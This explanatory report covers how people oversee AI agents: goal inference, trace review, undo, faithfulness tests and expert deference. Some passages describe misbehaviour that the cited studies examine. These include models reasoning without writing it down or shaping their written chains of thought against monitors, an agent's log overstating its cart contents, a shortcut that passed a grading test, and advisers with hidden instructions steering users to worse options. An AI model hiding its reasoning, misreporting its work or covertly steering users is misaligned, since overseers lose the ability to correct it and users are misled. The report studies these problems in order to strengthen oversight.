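The identifiability problem still applies to a language-model agent because one request can fit many goals, although the agent doesn't store its goal as a short list of weights that Dana could inspect. *GIST-CMTF* (Babu and Shukla, 2026) gives the example "take care of this email", which could mean summarising it, drafting a reply, sending one, archiving it or deleting it. The paper defines "wrong-goal execution" as carrying out a valid series of steps toward a goal the user didn't intend. If the agent deletes the email without any technical error, every step may look correct in its records.

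Babu and Shukla's system lists possible goals with a confidence for each. If the top goal's confidence is too low, or its lead over the next one is too small, the system asks the user to clarify. For instance, if drafting a reply gets 45% and archiving gets 40%, a lead of 5 points may be too small to act on. Once the goal is clear, the system shows the agent only the tool it needs next. Babu and Shukla compared their system with two others that never check their chosen goal, using 120 tasks and seven language models.

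| How the system chooses a goal | Wrong goal, ambiguous requests | Wrong goal, clear requests | Success, clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most likely goal | 46.8% | 8.6% | 90.4% |
| Takes the goal whose description best matches the request | 50.0% | 0% | 98.9% |
| Asks when unsure | 2.1% | 5.0% | 94.6% |

Across all tasks, asking reduced wrong-goal execution from 19.4% to 2.5% compared with taking the most likely goal, but it led to an unnecessary question on 16.8% of clear requests. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often requests are ambiguous. If the table's rates for ambiguous and clear requests held in practice, asking would lead to fewer wrong goals than matching descriptions only when more than about 9% of requests were ambiguous. It would still make sense to ask before deleting or sending anything, since those mistakes are hard to undo.

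The comparison may also overstate how common wrong-goal execution is in ordinary agents, because both of the other systems commit to a goal and then hide every tool that doesn't serve it. When the models could see all 32 tools, the researchers recorded no wrong-goal execution, although the models completed only 53.5% of the tasks. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 97.5% with all the tools visible, 88.3% when the system took the most likely goal, and 100% when the system could ask. For that model, committing too early did more harm than having too many tools. The tasks were also artificial, and no real users answered the questions.

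A question that offers specific goals avoids one difficulty in the robot study. Someone who hears "Do you want me to draft a reply or archive it?" can see what the agent might do and choose before it does any damage, so the question also serves as an explanation. It works less well if the right goal isn't among the options.

### Goals that people can read and edit

An agent could also keep a list of what it thinks the user wants and revise it as the conversation goes on. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, GOOD, in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. In their grocery example, the list begins with "buy cake ingredients". After some conversation, the agent changes this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then adds "no dairy".

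After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs and judges which fits the conversation better. A set earns two points for each win, and the system acts on sets that have a high enough share of points and enough comparisons. In the default settings, a set with five wins and no losses has an estimated win rate of 92%, which is above the 85% threshold. One loss would lower it to 79%. These percentages are based on the language model's judgements and haven't been tested as probabilities of what the user wants.

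In a test with 30 multiple-choice questions, such a system used pairwise comparison to find the correct answer every time it was among the candidate goals. But when the system had to generate the candidates itself, it was right only 33% of the time, about the same as a model that read the whole conversation. Ranking goals was therefore easier than generating them, so a user could contribute most by adding a goal the agent hadn't thought of. She can do this in one sentence if she can see the list.

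Nobody has yet shown that people can find and correct mistaken goals well with GOOD. In the experiments, language models played the users, and a language model did most of the scoring. At least one version of GOOD matched or beat the alternatives on task performance in every domain, at a modest extra cost. GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but this result followed from how the measure was defined, since it penalised any system without a visible list of goals. Ma and colleagues leave human corrections of the goals to future work.

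Editing the list of goals may also fail to change what the agent does, because the part of GOOD that chooses actions reads the conversation as well as the goals. If a user says early on that she wants no dairy and later deletes that goal, the agent can still leave butter out of the basket because of her original remark. A developer could check for this by deleting goals one at a time and seeing whether the agent's actions change accordingly.

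In *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues (2025) avoid that problem by using explicit logical rules. Suppose their agent recommends a run and the user objects that it is raining. The agent may be missing the fact that it is raining, a rule against ever suggesting a run in the rain, or just a preference for yoga on wet days. Each cause requires a different correction. The agent states the goal, the action and the relevant facts, and the user picks the part that is wrong. The agent then traces that part to a fact, rule or preference, and the user changes it.

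Because the agent derives its recommendations from these rules, the explanation shows what produced the advice, and editing the rules changes the agent's reasoning directly. Rules of this kind suit a narrow task like planning exercise better than the open-ended work people give to language models. Wolff and colleagues haven't tested the dialogue with users. They raise two issues that designers of any editable goal list have to address. A user may want an exception for today rather than a permanent change, and she shouldn't be able to change some parts of the agent because doing so could be unsafe.

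If the list of goals for Dana's agent included "avoid categories that need a manager's signature", she could delete it, but she would have to say whether the deletion applied to one claim or to all of them. The finance team would also want to stop her from deleting "follow company policy".

### Goals acquired in training

Dana's agent could have come to favour quick approval in two ways. She may have told it to get her claims through by Friday, and it may have taken this to mean that speed mattered more than accuracy. Or the developer may have trained it on past claims and rewarded it whenever one went through quickly, which taught it to avoid signatures. In the first case, it inferred the wrong goal for one task, while in the second it has a disposition, a tendency that it brings to every task, whatever the user asks for.

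Telling the agent that accuracy comes first should correct a goal it inferred, but may also suppress a disposition for a while, so Dana can't tell which she is dealing with from one correct claim. She can learn more by starting new sessions with neutral instructions. If the agent still avoids signatures, her request about Friday wasn't the cause, though the finance team's standing instructions might be. To check, someone with access to those instructions would have to remove them and repeat the test.

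Two test claims would show whether the signature requirement matters. Both would contain the same client dinner, but in one, client entertainment would no longer need a signature. If the agent repeatedly files the dinner correctly only in that version, it is responding to the requirement, not misreading the receipt. Michaud and colleagues similarly tested their reward model with handmade inputs. Their example is one of the closest to a goal error acquired in training, but it comes from a small grid, not a language model.

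A list of goals might not reveal a disposition, because the agent builds the list from the conversation. The agent could list "file claims accurately" and still avoid signatures, and Dana would then find no mistaken goal to delete.

Correcting a learned reward function directly changes a system's behaviour only if the system uses that reward when it acts. The robot in Merker and colleagues' example uses its learned reward to choose paths, so changing the reward's weights changes its behaviour. Developers also use learned rewards to train language models, but a trained model doesn't have to use the reward when it files a claim. If the developer discovers that the reward favoured quick approval, it has to correct the reward and train the model further, or try to change the model's disposition by editing or steering its internal states. The developer can then rerun the two test claims, along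 with claims that should need no signature, to check that the agent hasn't just learned to send every claim to a manager.

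## Finding and fixing errors in an agent's work

An agent with the right goal can still make mistakes. Dana's expense agent might read 30 receipts, look up exchange rates, fill in a claim and get one amount wrong. Dana has to find the error before she can correct it, and she mainly relies on the trace, the record of steps, reasons and sources that an agent shows its user.

### What agents show and what users can change

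*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft that combines many of the available tools. A lead agent makes a plan and directs other agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. In one example, an employee uses it to book a shuttle to work.

| Stage | What she sees | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | A plan in plain-language steps | Rewrite the steps, for example to name the right booking site |
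| While it works | A log of actions, screenshots and the live browser | Pause it, give instructions, or take over the browser and pick another seat |
| Before it pays | A request for approval | Approve or refuse |
| Afterwards | An answer and the steps behind it | Check the steps, ask questions or request more work |

Requests for approval come before actions that may be irreversible, according to Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*.

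The plan is probably the easiest of these to act on, because the agent works from the same steps the user edits. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing plans as computer programs. Programs would allow more flexible instructions, but people would find them harder to understand. A plan also can't reveal mistakes the agent hasn't made yet. "Find the ticket price" is a sensible step whether or not the agent later finds the right price.

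### Small errors in long traces

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find such mistakes. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Many of the results were still wrong. Participants and agent together failed in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and in five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site. In the hardest task, working out how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, ten of the twelve answers were wrong.

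Errors in the aquarium task usually occurred because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items when the cart contained only two, and the participant believed the log.

Participants found the text, plans and screenshots repetitive, so many looked only at the final answer or checked further only when something in it seemed odd. Both approaches miss an estimated ticket price, because it looks just like a real one. One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

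Larger systems produce even more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, gives an example from Magentic-One, the system from which Microsoft developed Magentic-UI. Magentic-One's five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart, producing a log of 7,230 words.

### Checking the process or the requirements

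A summary would be quicker to read, but someone has to decide what to include. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, such as a price for the right day, and the agent's assumptions, such as the family not bringing guests. Participants came back to a finished task and judged whether its answer was right, and they could still open the full trace.

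| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake, because visiting the aquarium's website, finding the prices and multiplying by four is a sensible procedure even if the agent made up one of the prices. A list of requirements directs attention to whether the agent found the prices.

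The comparison is rough, though, because each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, and some of the difference may come from the tasks. The accuracy figures for wrong answers are also based on only 23 judgements per summary. Participants got nine right with the flowchart and 15 with the specification. They took over two minutes longer with the specification, partly because they felt cut off from the context and went back to the full trace more often.

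For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. A green check marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. The table gives Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

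| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but they didn't find more of them. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new interface.

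The change in confidence matters more. With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so rechecking only the doubtful cases would have caught some mistakes. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both, so their doubts no longer helped identify mistakes.

The check marks may have misled participants. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a participant saw a green check whenever the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met. A system that checked requirements against independent evidence might do better. Dana's finance team could also keep the list but replace each mark with a link to the receipt, so that she has to tick off each requirement herself.

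With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the time taken to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, and the interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the difference between the two interfaces smaller than it would be in everyday use, when people put in less effort.

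### Right for the request, wrong for the user

Some mistakes don't appear as errors in any trace. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. She checks the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the website and fits her budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, she owes a surcharge because the agent had assumed that all the children were state residents, who pay less.

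The paper calls the agent's answer task-valid, because it satisfied the request, but not user-valid, because it didn't suit this teacher. A better agent might not avoid the problem, since she hadn't said in her request where the children lived. The same problem arose in the earlier aquarium task, where the agent usually assumed that the family came from out of state and only two participants noticed.

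The proposed remedy is to show the user the alternatives the agent didn't choose. The teacher would see both the resident and non-resident prices and could pick the right one before buying. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, except that it describes a different choice by the agent instead of a change in the person's circumstances.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis with 48 people who knew some statistics. The two questions were whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a capuchin monkey group affects its chance of winning a fight. Experts had produced defensible analyses of both, with results ranging from negative to positive. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question, always the one with the highest or lowest result, and either three or nine analyses for the other. Participants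 gave their best guess at the answer to each question before and after seeing the analyses.

The main measure was how much weight they put on an extreme result:

weight = (final guess − first guess) / (result shown − first guess)

If someone expects an effect of 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6, the weight is 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28 on average, so this person would move only to about 3. The researchers treat a high weight as overreliance, and by their standards the reduction was very large (effect size −0.63). Final guesses were also closer to the middle of the nine results (−0.38).

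However, people spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing several analyses than one. On nine-point scales, they rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. Their ratings of productive effort, the kind that helps people learn, rose by only 0.18, and the interval for that figure includes zero. Showing nine analyses instead of three seemed to add a little benefit and a little work, but none of those differences was clear. Three may therefore be a sensible number to start with.

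The single analysis was always extreme, so the experiment shows how much alternatives help when the agent's analysis is unusual. They would probably help less when its result is typical. There was also no correct answer, so the study measured whether participants became less attached to one result, not whether they corrected a mistake.

Still, people are unlikely to think of the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model to change. The teacher would have had the same difficulty, because she didn't know that residency affected the price.

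### Flagging choices while the agent works

A second language model can also point out an agent's choices before the agent finishes. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a chat panel beside the main agent's window. Its model reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and output, and lists decisions that the user's request left open. In the paper's example, a product manager asks for an app to organise potluck dinners, and Sidecar points out the formula the agent chose to calculate how many dishes each event needs. She can ask Sidecar about the formula or draft an instruction to change it. Sidecar can't alter the agent's work itself, so the change happens only if she sends the instruction.

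Sixteen people made either short videos or simple web apps, once with Sidecar and once without. They typically waited a little over a minute for the agent. Six participants said Sidecar helped them discover unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One of them realised what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, this participant had understood what the agent was doing only after seeing the finished screen.

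With Sidecar, participants spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, compared with 35% without it, and they felt more involved in the work. But the median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5.0 out of 7. Suggestions about steps too far ahead were especially tiring. The right level of detail also depended on the person. A designer who couldn't code had no use for a warning about the algorithm and would have preferred to know where the agent got the spacing and font.

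Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished work was better or how many unwanted decisions people missed. Some participants also paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, so they may have overlooked mistakes that Sidecar didn't list.

### Asking first or showing afterwards

Both approaches try to find out what the user wants, but at different times. Mozannar and colleagues argue for settling ambiguities before the work starts, because an agent may run for hours and redoing the work takes far more effort than answering a question. In Babu and Shukla's experiment, asking first sharply reduced the number of wrong goals, which supports this approach for requests like "take care of this email".

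An agent can't ask the user about a choice it doesn't know it will face. For example, it doesn't learn that an aquarium charges residents less until it reaches the website, where a visitor has to tick a box to get the lower price. Users can't anticipate everything either, and many participants in the first Magentic-UI study changed their requests after seeing some results.

Once work is under way, Magentic-UI asks the user for help only after its other agents have failed. Its designers chose this rule by trying the system out, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile. Several participants wanted the system to ask more questions, preferably all at once.

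Whether the agent should ask Dana about a choice beforehand or show it to her afterwards depends on how often it would get the choice wrong and how long asking, reviewing and redoing take. Suppose a question takes her 15 seconds to answer and redoing a claim takes her 10 minutes. Asking about a choice saves time if the agent would otherwise get it wrong more than 2.5% of the time. If the agent makes 20 choices per claim and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, asking about all of them takes five minutes, while redoing the wrong ones takes four on average. Showing her the choices afterwards would then be slightly better, provided that she reviews them in less than a minute and notices every wrong one. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study caught only about half the wrong answers, so it is optimistic to assume she would notice them all.

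The calculation also assumes that the teacher can redo the work. If she learns about the residents' price only at the aquarium's entrance, she can't get her money back. The agent should find the prices on its own, show her both, and wait for her choice before paying. It then asks after the search has found the options, but before the payment, which is hard to reverse. None of these studies compared asking first with showing afterwards, so when to use each remains a matter of judgement.

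### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers test whether coding agents can do ordinary scientific work. They divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it as it runs and auditing its work afterwards.

In the audit, researchers reviewed how an agent had worked and found a mistake that the test of its answer had missed. The agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the test marked it correct.

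In the Magentic-UI studies, people accepted wrong answers because the process looked sensible, whereas here a faulty process gave a right answer. Whether the answer or the process deserves more attention depends on whether anyone will use the process again. Someone who wants one aquarium price only needs the right price, but the fly shortcut would give a wrong answer on the next set of flies. Checking against a specification would catch the shortcut only if someone had thought to list "average each fly first" as a requirement.

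The lead researcher monitored the work with a simple plot instead of a long log. It showed the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If the lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look fine even when every label is attached to the wrong video frame. This can happen when an agent moves data between the programming languages Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. The team examined runs after they had ended, so the example helps show what a monitor should display, but not whether people would spot the problem in time to stop the agent.

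The researchers also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. A short prompt gave it only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a long one added intermediate steps and helper functions. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. The supervisor worried that a long prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the test. Dana would be happy to include the solution in her prompt, as long as writing it took less time than filing the claim herself.

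### Which actions can be undone

Finding a mistake is useful only if someone can still fix it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and apply the classes to 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. The expense-office examples were written for this report.

| Class | Example | Tools, by draft label |
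|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a receipt | 333 |
| Restorable: the earlier state can come back exactly | Changing a private draft after saving a copy | 31 |
| Compensable: a further step fixes it at a known cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee | 18 |
| Hard to recover: repair needs another person or unlimited effort | Removing a colleague's access to a folder | 39 |
| Irreversible | Emailing a receipt to a client | 115 |

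Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are labeled irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the user has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting an email from the sent folder doesn't undo sending it, because the recipient may have read it.

The labels are only drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and agreed with the draft label for 75 of 148. Nearly all the other ratings placed the tool in a less reversible class. The sample included all 31 tools labeled restorable, but he rated only two tools in the whole sample as restorable. His review suggests that the draft labels overstate how reversible the tools are, though it wasn't an independent check.

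Classifying actions this way didn't reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recordings of an older model doing 1,209 harmless tasks. The policy would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per task, practically as often as a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. In a small set of recorded attacks, it would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 cases, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. The improvement came entirely from treating web browsing as a way for data to leak out.

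Undo commands can also do damage by removing other people's changes. In one test, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both edits. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, and when the agent and colleague had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged. In another test, an agent saved a change in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, and a colleague then saved another. The usual command for undoing the latest saved change removed the colleague's change and left the agent's in place. If the finance team has corrected an amount in Dana's claim since the agent filed it, restoring yesterday's version would bring back the wrong amount.

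### Rolling back the agent and the world

A repair has to keep an agent's memory of what happened consistent with everything the agent changed. If Dana tells the agent that it picked the wrong category, the agent may update its memory, but the claim is still waiting for payment in the wrong category. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) makes this point about corrections that change only an agent's information. Conversely, after someone restores the claim, the agent's notes may still describe a version that no longer exists.

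*AgentRewind* (2026) addresses both problems by restoring the agent's working memory and environment to the same earlier point. It keeps a record of what the agent learned from the failed attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat that attempt.

Returning an agent to an earlier point can cause new mistakes when its first attempt had effects outside the system. Suppose Dana's agent submits a claim, the company pays it, and she then returns the agent to a point before the submission. The agent submits the claim again in slightly different words, and the payment system treats it as a new claim and pays again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, warns about such duplicates. The remedy is to record every irreversible action and reuse its result instead of repeating the action. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey described any way to roll back.

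### Recovery for other people

Public descriptions of agents rarely explain how anyone can repair the harm agents cause. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and recorded what a reader could clearly learn from each.

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent uses | 40 |
| A trace of its actions | 37 |
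| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to recover from a mistake | 2 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 |

Another 38 documents covered recovery in part, often by mentioning human review or saved copies without explaining which effects these could reverse. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, since a retry doesn't undo what the first attempt did, such as sending an email. The one clear account of contesting an action came from general work on designing contestable AI, not from a description of a running agent.

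One person did most of the classification, and Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, so the counts don't show how common these features are. Companies may also have controls they don't publish. But a person harmed by an agent can't use a procedure she has never heard of, so the lack of public information is a problem in itself.

The person who needs an error fixed is often not the one who gave the agent its task. Lena, whose invoice a company's agent rejected, can't open the agent's trace, and her legal options are limited. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving every consequential action an identifier that leads to the responsible organisation, the record of what happened and someone who can review the action. If the rejection notice included this identifier, Lena could ask for a correction without knowing anything about the agent.

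Someone at the company must also be able to act on her complaint. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, challenge its output or make it redo the work, and to give those people enough time and training.

Organisations can also make some actions easier to reverse. If Dana's finance team held every claim for a day before paying it, she would have time to spot a wrong one and withdraw it without anyone having to recover the money. The delay wouldn't help with an email the agent had already sent to a client.

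## Inaccurate explanations and readers who defer to them

If Dana's finance team holds every claim for a day, she has time to correct the ones her agent got wrong. But an explanation can still mislead her. It may give the wrong cause, so that she changes something that makes no difference, or it may be convincing but wrong or one-sided, so that she approves a faulty claim.

### Testing whether an explanation names the real cause

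The usual test of faithfulness is to change only the stated cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the agent tells Dana that it filed her client dinner as a travel meal because the receipt was blurry. The developer can give it a sharp copy of the receipt in a new session, so that its earlier answer doesn't influence it, and repeat the test because a language model's answers can vary from run to run. If the agent chooses travel meals in 18 of 20 runs with the blurry receipt and 17 of 20 with the sharp one, rescanning won't help Dana. If the second figure is 3 of 20 instead, the explanation was right and rescanning will usually work.

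This test can miss a real cause. Suppose the agent chooses travel meals whenever the receipt is blurry or client entertainment needs a signature. When both are true, removing only one doesn't change the choice. The developer can discover this by removing them separately and then together. Even the simple test is useful to Dana, though, because she learns that a sharper receipt won't be enough.

An explanation can also include a real cause and leave out a bigger one. Researchers test for such omissions by adding an influence themselves and checking whether the model's explanation reveals it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses several such tests. In one, the model answers science questions that come with a hint about the answer. In another, it gives advice after receiving stored information about the user that could sway the advice. A separate monitor reads the model's reasoning, but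 not its final answer, and tries to identify the influence.

To test the agent's explanations, Dana's developer could add a line to its instructions saying that claims needing a signature take an extra week. If the agent then starts filing client dinners as travel meals and cites the date on the receipt as its reason, its explanation leaves out the cause. If its filing doesn't change, its failure to mention the delay doesn't show whether its explanations are accurate.

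### Counterfactuals that models give about themselves

Omar's lender can compute a counterfactual by running its scoring model on changed records. People using a language model may be tempted to just ask it for one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have made the risk low, and the model answers that a blood pressure of 110 would have.

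Mayne and colleagues check two properties of such answers. A counterfactual is valid if the model really does change its prediction when it sees the altered record in a new session. It is minimal if no smaller change would have worked. They measure how far a valid counterfactual overshoots as:

excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, z\*)

Here z is the original record, z′ is the model's counterfactual, and z\* is the closest record that changes the prediction. The distance d is the average change across all features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's range. Suppose blood pressure is one of four features and runs from 90 to 190 in the data, and the prediction actually changes at 125. The answer of 110 is valid, with an excess distance of (25 − 10)/100/4 = 0.04. An answer of 130 would be invalid, because a patient who lowered his blood pressure to 130 would still count as high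 risk.

To find where each model's predictions changed, the researchers built three small datasets containing every combination of values for two to four features and had the model make a prediction for each one. They tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, asking first for a counterfactual and then for the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
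|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, income data, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Answers that were exactly minimal, all data | 3% | 15% |
| Excess distance of valid answers from OpenAI's o3 (income, house prices, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

Without further instructions, the models suggested far larger changes than necessary. When asked what would make it value a house at more than $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset, with the most floors, bathrooms and bedrooms, in 46% of its answers. Those answers were correct but almost useless to the owner of a smaller house. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually suggested one too small to alter their predictions.

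The second mistake would be worse for Omar. Advice from a lender's language model to clear his whole balance and double his income would require more than necessary, but it would work. If the model told him to cut his card utilisation to 40% instead, he could spend months doing so and get rejected again.

The models' predictions were fairly stable, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 ways for one model, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under every wording. More capable models were not reliably better at the task. Newer ones may be, but a lender can check each counterfactual by running it through the model before showing it to anyone. If the counterfactual changes the record more than necessary, the lender can search for a closer record that also works. This takes seconds for a record with four features,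 but checking one counterfactual for an agent might mean repeating an hour of work in a copy of its environment where it can't send anything or make payments.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An overseer can read it for signs of a mistake or a wrong goal, but a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, or shape what it writes.

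OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured both possibilities by testing how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, as could models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence linking better text prediction to silent reasoning.

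If Dana's agent can choose a category without writing down why, she can't conclude much when its reasoning never mentions signatures. The two test claims described earlier, identical except for whether client entertainment needs a signature, avoid this problem because they test what the agent does.

Training may also be able to make reasoning more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for having high mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent files half of all dinners as travel and half as entertainment, the mutual information is one bit when its reasoning always shows which category it will choose, and zero when its reasoning is the same for both. The method improved monitoring of three models whose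 reasoning had become less informative. It uses no monitor during training, which avoids the danger of teaching a model to satisfy one.

Readers can sometimes predict an AI agent's output perfectly from its stated reasoning, even if that reasoning is wrong about the cause. Suppose an agent writes, "The receipt is blurry, so I will file this as a travel meal." A reader can predict the category from this sentence even if the agent chose it to avoid needing a signature. To check whether the blur affected the choice, the developer would still need to substitute a clear receipt and see whether the category changes.

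### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

An explanation can also fail because its reader accepts it too easily. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) begins with the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. It describes a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what.

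The participants used an AI coding agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end an advice programme for farms. They had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

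Without participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option their agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was instructed to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the option the agent preferred 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. Afterwards, they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

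This is evidence of deference rather than error, because neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong view on how to weight farms loses little by taking the agent's suggestion, and there is no way to tell from the trial who was persuaded and who just went along. But the choices could affect the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, predictions based only on the agent's randomly assigned preferences were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

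KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. That is a flaw, but the late registration is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

This deference makes mistakes harder for the next reader to find. A manager at the cooperative would see a sensible argument for yield per hectare in the analyst's name, and she would not know that a coin flip had picked that measure. If ten teams used the same model with the same preference, she might take their agreement as independent confirmation. The researchers warn about this false consensus, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

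Removing the agent would not clearly help. In the same report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The researchers instead suggest that agents present the best case for both sides or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not prevent deference, since participants readily switched after taking a side, but it would leave a record of the switch. Presenting both sides seems more promising, because in the data-analysis experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw several defensible analyses gave less weight to an extreme one.

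People have also deferred to AI advice that favored a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about five to eight. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful. A developer who asks users whether an explanation helped would therefore miss most of the harm.

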